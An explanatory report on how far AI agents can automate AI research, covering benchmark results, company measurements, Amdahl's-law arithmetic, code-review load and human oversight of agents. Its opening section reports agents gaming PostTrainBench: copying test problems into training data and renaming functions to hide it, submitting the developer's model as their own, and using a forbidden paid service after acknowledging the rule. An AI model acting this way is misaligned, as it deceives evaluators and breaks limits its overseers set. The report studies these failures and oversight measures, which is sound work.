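
Another language model checked each run's code and data for cheating, and any flagged run received only the base model's score. The checker raised 23 flags across five newly tested agents, 12 of them in the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score. In one run, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

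Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, repeatedly failed to train one base model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged.

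There is also some doubt about the best-known win, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% on function calling with Gemma. The agent often trained on the function-calling test data, which the publisher had confusingly labelled "train", with three of the four base models. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check for cheating, since a flagged run would have scored close to zero, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss cheating. Our six people would have to review an agent's training data before relying on its score, which they wouldn't need to do if they had collected the data themselves.

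### Higher scores since March

By the time *PostTrainBench* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, the best agent's score had risen to 27.9%. Results from November 2026 are higher still:

| Agent and scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.2% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
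| Developers' tuned versions | 51.1% |

These figures come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes the scaffold in the fifth row. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives 33.8% for Opus 4.8 instead, so small differences between agents don't mean much. The benchmark's maintainers revised it in July to make cheating harder, so scores from before and after may not be strictly comparable.

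Rank and colleagues predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They expected that going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers. Newer agents have passed 30%, partly through distillation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% in Gao and colleagues' own tests and used a larger teacher model in 10 of its 28 runs. The rules allow this, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can be a relatively simple way to raise a score.

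With TrainExplorer, GLM-5.2 scored 92% on function calling, better than the developers' 85%, but only 11% on competition mathematics, compared with the developers' 29%. Competition mathematics accounts for about a third of the remaining gap in the overall score, and creative writing for another quarter.

### Giving agents an engineer's experience

Experienced engineers know many small things that are hard to find in a manual, such as running a short trial before a long job. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote this kind of knowledge down as procedures for an agent:

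- Look at the test's exact format before building the training data.
- Always use the same training software, so that results stay comparable.
- Run a small trial before a full training run.
- After each test, read 15 random answers and classify the main faults as problems of data, training or format.
- Record every experiment and use the record to plan the next one.

With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. This gain of 3.7 points is hard to interpret, because the two available scores for the model without the procedures differ by 3 points. Rank and colleagues measured 20.2%, not 23.2%, on a different type of GPU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's improvement, from 12.1% to 19.6%, is more convincing.

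Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one at a time and tested GPT-5.4 on one base model. Without the record of experiments, the share of testing commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, partly because the agent lost track of which model it should be testing. Without the training procedure, the overall score fell to 20.2%, below the 26.7% the agent achieved with no procedures. Perhaps the remaining instructions depended on a standard setup that was no longer there. But results varied so much between runs that the low score may also have been due to chance.

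TrainExplorer addresses another weakness of agents, their tendency to stick with their first idea. Its developers collected more than 300 papers on training, written by researchers who had already done many of the experiments. A planning agent picks suitable methods from these papers before new experiments start. Each experiment then changes only one part of the data or the training, as in the ablations Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3. GLM-5.2 changed strategy 37.5% of the time in TrainExplorer, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code, and its score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%.

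Gao and colleagues put the experience into the agent's weights instead. They built 281 practice tasks from research papers and an evaluation platform, had strong models attempt them, and kept the attempts that were well run and had improved the trained model. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on these attempts, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%.

Even good agents run many experiments that don't help. In Gao and colleagues' tests, about half of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training runs improved on its best result so far, compared with 112 of GPT-5.4's 586 runs (19%). This is affordable with a small model on one GPU. With a model the size of K2-Horizon's flagship, a success rate of one in five would be far too expensive, and someone would have to choose the experiments much more carefully.

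In Autoresearch, a 2026 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model, and a program measures whether the loss or the efficiency has improved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with PostTrainBench among the tasks that a program can score. People decided in advance what counts as an improvement in both tasks.

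### What OpenAI measures

Companies see how agents perform in real research, which benchmarks can't measure. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent output a day at public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agent running time overtook human working time in June and was soon 3.1 times as long.

Agents have also taken over some of the help that researchers used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Each researcher also runs more experiments than before, though the growth in the company's computing power is another possible reason for that.

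In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that this claim is based on the company's own metrics. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

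OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and the rates exclude the uncertain ones. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs had started crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two to three days.

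Anthropic's result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic counts a task as a success only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI also counts tasks that succeeded with human help. If 80 of 100 tasks succeeded at OpenAI and people corrected the agent in half of those, Anthropic's definition would give a success rate of 40%. The two companies also sort tasks differently, Anthropic by how clearly they are specified and OpenAI by how long they take. A well-specified task may take longer than one with no clear specification.

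A Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded. It could see that an engineer had accepted the result, but the engineer might have missed an error. An independent human check of a sample of tasks would show how often this happens, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

Anthropic's clearest result comes from a narrow task that it gives each new model before release. The model must make a program that trains a small neural network run faster without changing what the program computes. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting the same improvement in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. Still, the scoring leaves little room for leniency, because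 it depends on how fast the program runs and whether it passes its checks.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Several Claude models received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which also had access to the rest of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

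The test was easy for the models to win because the researchers' choices were known to be poor. Anthropic says it isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it ran a second test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two results to estimate how often a model's suggestion would be better overall. If w is the share of moments at which the researcher is going wrong, then

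share of better suggestions = 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If researchers go wrong a fifth of the time, the model would do better than they do at about 29% of moments. It would do better at half of them only if researchers went wrong 68% of the time. These estimates assume that both sets are typical, which they may not be. But they suggest that an engineer shouldn't let the model choose every step, though she might ask its opinion when she is stuck.

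In another study, published in April 2026, agents ran their own experiments on an AI safety problem. They had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between two reference results:

gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct answers − weak supervisor's result)

For example, if the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the Claude-based agents recovered 97%.

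The agents worked for 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 worth of computing. People had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those in Anthropic's products, so engineers couldn't simply adopt the method.

### What employees think

Surveys can cover work that no test measures. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

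METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier survey. Anthropic had used that survey in a February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence for this. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

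The March poll seems to share at least one of these problems, since employees still had to imagine how much they would have done without AI. A better method would be to randomly assign similar tasks to people with and without the agent and measure how long they took. That would be difficult at a company where almost everyone now works with agents, and the tools may have changed by the time the results are in.

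### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that a program can't grade. They considered sending the agents' papers to a conference for anonymous review, but reviewers' decisions are too unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company could also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

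They therefore took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and separate credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

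The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the experiments. Nearly all of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve.

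The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

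The agents also struggled to act on criticism. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and across fifteen rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, including that the test cases were hand-picked. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of collecting better data, even though both agents had spent less than half of the $3,000.

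In Epoch AI's terms, the agents built and ran their experiments well but were weak at deciding, analysing and communicating. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Unlike the agents in PostTrainBench, these agents didn't cheat in any significant way. They gave up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support and provided code to reproduce every result. This may be partly because Opus 4.8 is a newer model. There was also no automatic score that they could raise by copying the answers.

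Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model or scaffold. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

They also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of open questions like these and how much consists of improving a known score. The health agency's request is mostly the second kind, and an agent could probably make good progress on it overnight. The agency's staff would still have to make sure that the 300 questions resemble what nurses ask, because the agent will train the model for those questions whether or not they do.

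## How human labour limits the scaling of autonomous systems

The health agency's staff need the same amount of time to check the test questions no matter how fast the agent trains the model. Agents speed up only the work they do themselves, so as they get faster, human work takes up a larger share of the total time.

### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

Suppose improving the assistant takes our six people 100 hours, and an agent can do 90 hours of that work 50 times as fast. The agent needs 1.8 hours and the people still need 10, so the project takes 11.8 hours, which is about 8.5 times as fast. The work that still needs people grows from 10% of the project's time to 85%.

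The general formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. Let p be the share of the work that agents take over, and s the number of times faster they do it. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes 1 − p and the agents' part takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the agent does 90% of the work (p = 0.9), the speed-up cannot exceed 10 however large s is, because people still need 10 of the original 100 hours for their share. Making the agent ten times faster, from s = 50 to s = 500, raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.8. Keeping s at 50 and giving the agent half of the remaining human work (p = 0.95) raises it from 8.5 to 14.5.

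The law assumes that the job stays the same, that its steps follow one another, and that the agent's work creates no new work for people. The last assumption often fails. If our six people need a tenth of the time the agent's tasks originally took to check its work, that adds 9 hours and reduces the speed-up from 8.5 to 4.8.

The law also describes a single project. An organisation can hire more people or run several projects at once, so the law limits only how much each person can get done, much as the time per request limits how many driverless cars one remote worker can help.

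### When people can change what they do

The assumption that the job stays the same is also doubtful. If code becomes easier to produce, researchers may write more of it and rely less on other ways of making progress. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like engines and wheels in a car factory. The higher σ is, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

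In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR applies this to Anthropic, whose contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, then

uplift = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as making researchers twice as fast at everything they do. At σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, so the uplift can't exceed 2. But code output couldn't more than double either, because every line would need a fixed amount of other work. An eightfold increase in code output rules out σ = 0, if the extra lines are comparable to the old ones.

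For other values of σ, Kwa works out how large g must be to produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less time on it, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times as much, and this frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel partly by luck, since they do so only when output has grown about 7.4-fold.

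Kwa lowers his central estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. The bigger uncertainty is what a line of code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.

His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush suspects that AI code is wordier and that much of it has very little value, so that the real increase may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. At σ = 1, that would be an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa's result changes little when he varies σ in the model, but it depends much more on the quality of the code, which he can't observe from outside the company.

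A faster researcher doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need processors. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026, quoted by Kwa, that AI had left it "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than in research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published how it assessed this, so outsiders can't tell how far short it was.

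### More code than people can read

In many companies, colleagues review a proposed code change, called a pull request, before merging it into the shared code. When agents write more changes, these reviewers have more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The monthly average per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

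AI doesn't explain all of that. The researchers' main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing developers with themselves before they started using AI and with colleagues in the same months. Developers decided for themselves when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewing changed as a result:

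| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of pull requests tripled, people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the new problems may take longer to appear. He and colleagues can't tell which, because their data don't cover security incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and not statistically significant.

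This company sells business software and doesn't train large models, but Anthropic, which does, describes the same problem. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review has become "a new bottleneck". Claude now reviews proposed changes too. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past work, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so an AI reviewer is a useful addition. The test doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs they had caught.

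A shortage of human labour slows a system down only if someone requires the work to wait for a human. Neither company stopped merging code when review fell behind. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output kept growing, and the shortage of reviewers mostly meant that people checked the code less carefully.

### Human judgement as a fixed ceiling

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on whether AI will automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with firm views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off early.

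One argument for slower progress is that the remaining human work is of a different kind from the work agents have taken over. Software can check whether code runs, but not whether a research programme is worth starting. Improving agents at tasks with clear goals would then bring developers to the remaining work sooner without helping them automate it. Kirgis and colleagues provide good evidence for this view: they had experts review papers by AI agents, and the experts rejected the research even though the engineering worked. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

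Anthropic doubts that the need for human judgement will hold progress back much. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. The company describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and only the rest is accelerated, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 20, so human judgement could limit progress and still allow a very large acceleration.

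That percentage is asserted rather than measured, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimates of uplift. If agents already did 95% of the work and the total uplift were 2.5, they would be doing their share only about 2.7 times as fast as people, yet they write code far faster than that. People probably still do well over 5% of the work, including reviewing, explaining tasks and untangling failed attempts. The ceiling may therefore be lower than Anthropic suggests, though it won't necessarily stay there.

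### A ceiling that moves

Each increase in p, the automated share of the work, raises the limit on the overall speedup. The limit is 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, and at 100% Amdahl's law sets no limit. In the fastest scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, the faster research produces AI that can do more of the work, and this repeats until people have almost nothing left to do.

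The human share of the work has been falling. For a year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often, even on its most open-ended tasks. Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste much as they became able to explain jokes, which they were once bad at.

Human work won't necessarily shrink as people do a smaller share of today's tasks, because researchers may keep finding that further progress requires something new that agents can't yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model. In that case, research could speed up a great deal while people remained essential to it.

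Agents can also run out of things to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect "growth spurts" if AI gets much better at improving some parts of training than others. Amdahl's law applies here to computing power, as it did earlier to hours. If two parts of training each use half the computing power and agents can improve only one of them, then even reducing that part's use almost to zero leaves training needing about half as much computing power as before.

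Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could keep accelerating progress by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or processors. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating, each turn of the loop has to return more than it started with:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

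The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point. The first factor is taken to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to add at least 15% to research effort.

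To compare this with experience, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported in the March 2026 survey, and assume that AI gave no gain when Claude Code first appeared in February 2025. The index rose by 16 points in that time, so each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

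The result depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements outside pre-training are included. Using that figure instead of a tripling lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But replacing the fourfold gain with Kwa's 2.5 gives only about 6% per point, which is below both thresholds. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, and can't yet establish whether AI companies have reached the threshold.

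Even if AI research does accelerate, the gains might be narrow. Agents could become excellent at improving training code without getting better at work where success is hard to check. Developers would still need to pay experts in other fields for examples and judgements. Toner and colleagues list such "last-mile" data as a possible limit on what highly automated AI research could achieve outside AI companies.

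### Waiting for computing power

Computing power may be a tighter constraint than human labour. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but if the company has processors for only five, the other 95 have to wait. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labour with the same computing power makes research only 3.5 times as fast. If research needed experiments and labour in fixed proportions, the extra labour would not speed it up at all. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well experiments and labour can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

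Results from small experiments don't always hold at larger scales. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small computing budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. A team or agent that tested only at the small scale would have badly underestimated the transformer. Some discoveries may therefore have to wait until someone has enough computing power to test them at full size.

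Computing power is growing too. Kwa puts the growth at about threefold a year, which by itself speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 each year under Greenblatt's formula. More capable models also bring in money for more processors. But this expansion depends on construction, power grids and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

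The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't run out of budget, but their projects were small. At the scale of a frontier model, scarce computing power makes good judgement more valuable, because a badly chosen experiment wastes so much of it. A shortage of processors therefore reduces the benefit of adding more agents, and it may also be a reason to keep experienced people choosing which experiments to run.

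### People who stay on purpose

Some human work may be worth keeping even when agents no longer need the help. Toner and colleagues expect that as agents do more of the research, people will understand less of it and have less time to notice a dangerous capability or an unwanted goal. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of frontier AI.

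Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, since agents leave detailed logs, software can monitor them constantly, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check the work. Automation could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people who stop working with the code lose the knowledge they need to find errors.

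Oversight needn't slow work down much if people concentrate on a few decisions. If human approval takes up 2% of the original work, the whole process can still become up to 50 times faster under Amdahl's law. A company could require a person's decision before it starts a large training run, divides computing power between teams or releases a model, without making anyone read every line of code. However, the 2% has to include the time people need to understand what they are approving. A manager who approves a decision after spending five minutes on an agent's summary provides little of the protection that oversight is meant to give.

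Competition makes even useful checks hard to keep. A company that waits for its reviewers may fall behind one that doesn't, and Toner and colleagues expect this pressure to make developers automate as fast as they can. Anthropic similarly thinks a pause would achieve much less if one company did it alone. A company can still decide to keep people involved, but this will probably be easier to maintain if its competitors have to do the same.

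### Two kinds of human labour

A doctor at the health agency may have to approve every dosage the assistant suggests, however reliable it becomes, just as the bank clerk approves an agent's payments. If she corrects one dosage in twenty in the first year and one in ten thousand by the third, she still spends the same hours on approvals, but by then almost entirely so that someone is accountable.

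A reviewer who gets tired and approves everything without reading it spends fewer hours and makes fewer corrections, even if the AI assistant is as unreliable as ever. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the company adopted AI. The records don't show whether those reviewers had read the code and found nothing wrong.

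Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and they recommend using several together because each can mislead. Some of them could help show whether agents really need less human help:

| What to measure | If agents fail less | If people only check less |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time fixing and redoing agents' work | Less time reviewing |
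| Defects in work that nobody reviewed | Fewer | As many as before, or more |
| When people discover defects | Fewer at every stage | More of them after release |
| What agents may do without approval | More, after defects have fallen | More, before defects have fallen |
| Agents working alone, compared with agents and people together | The advantage of having people shrinks | The advantage stays the same |

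A comparison of how much human labour projects need over time has to keep the difficulty of the work about the same. The number of employees is a poor measure of that need. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, because agents make each of them more productive, so a company might hire more researchers even as each project needs fewer.

Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work is the most informative, but only if the work to be reviewed is chosen at random. Otherwise, reviewers choose the changes that look risky, and these may contain more defects even when review works well. Suppose a company picks 500 of 1,000 changes at random for human review and later finds 5 defects in the reviewed changes and 25 in the rest. Review prevented about 20 defects. If the same test a year later finds 2 and 3 defects, review is preventing almost none,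 and the company can decide whether it still wants human review for the sake of accountability.

Better measurements may not end the disagreement about where autonomous systems are heading. Toner and colleagues found that both sides at their workshop could explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some saw a lasting weakness, and others saw poor software that someone would soon fix. It is easier to settle whether people still prevent failures in a particular kind of work today.

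Companies would have to collect most of this information themselves. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of tracking defects by level of review as low to moderate, partly because much of the work mixes human and AI contributions. They also expect companies to be reluctant to publish results that expose weak oversight, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. Some records already exist. The company in He and colleagues' study logs who reviewed each pull request and which changes it later reversed, so it could start by randomly selecting the pull requests that a person has to read.
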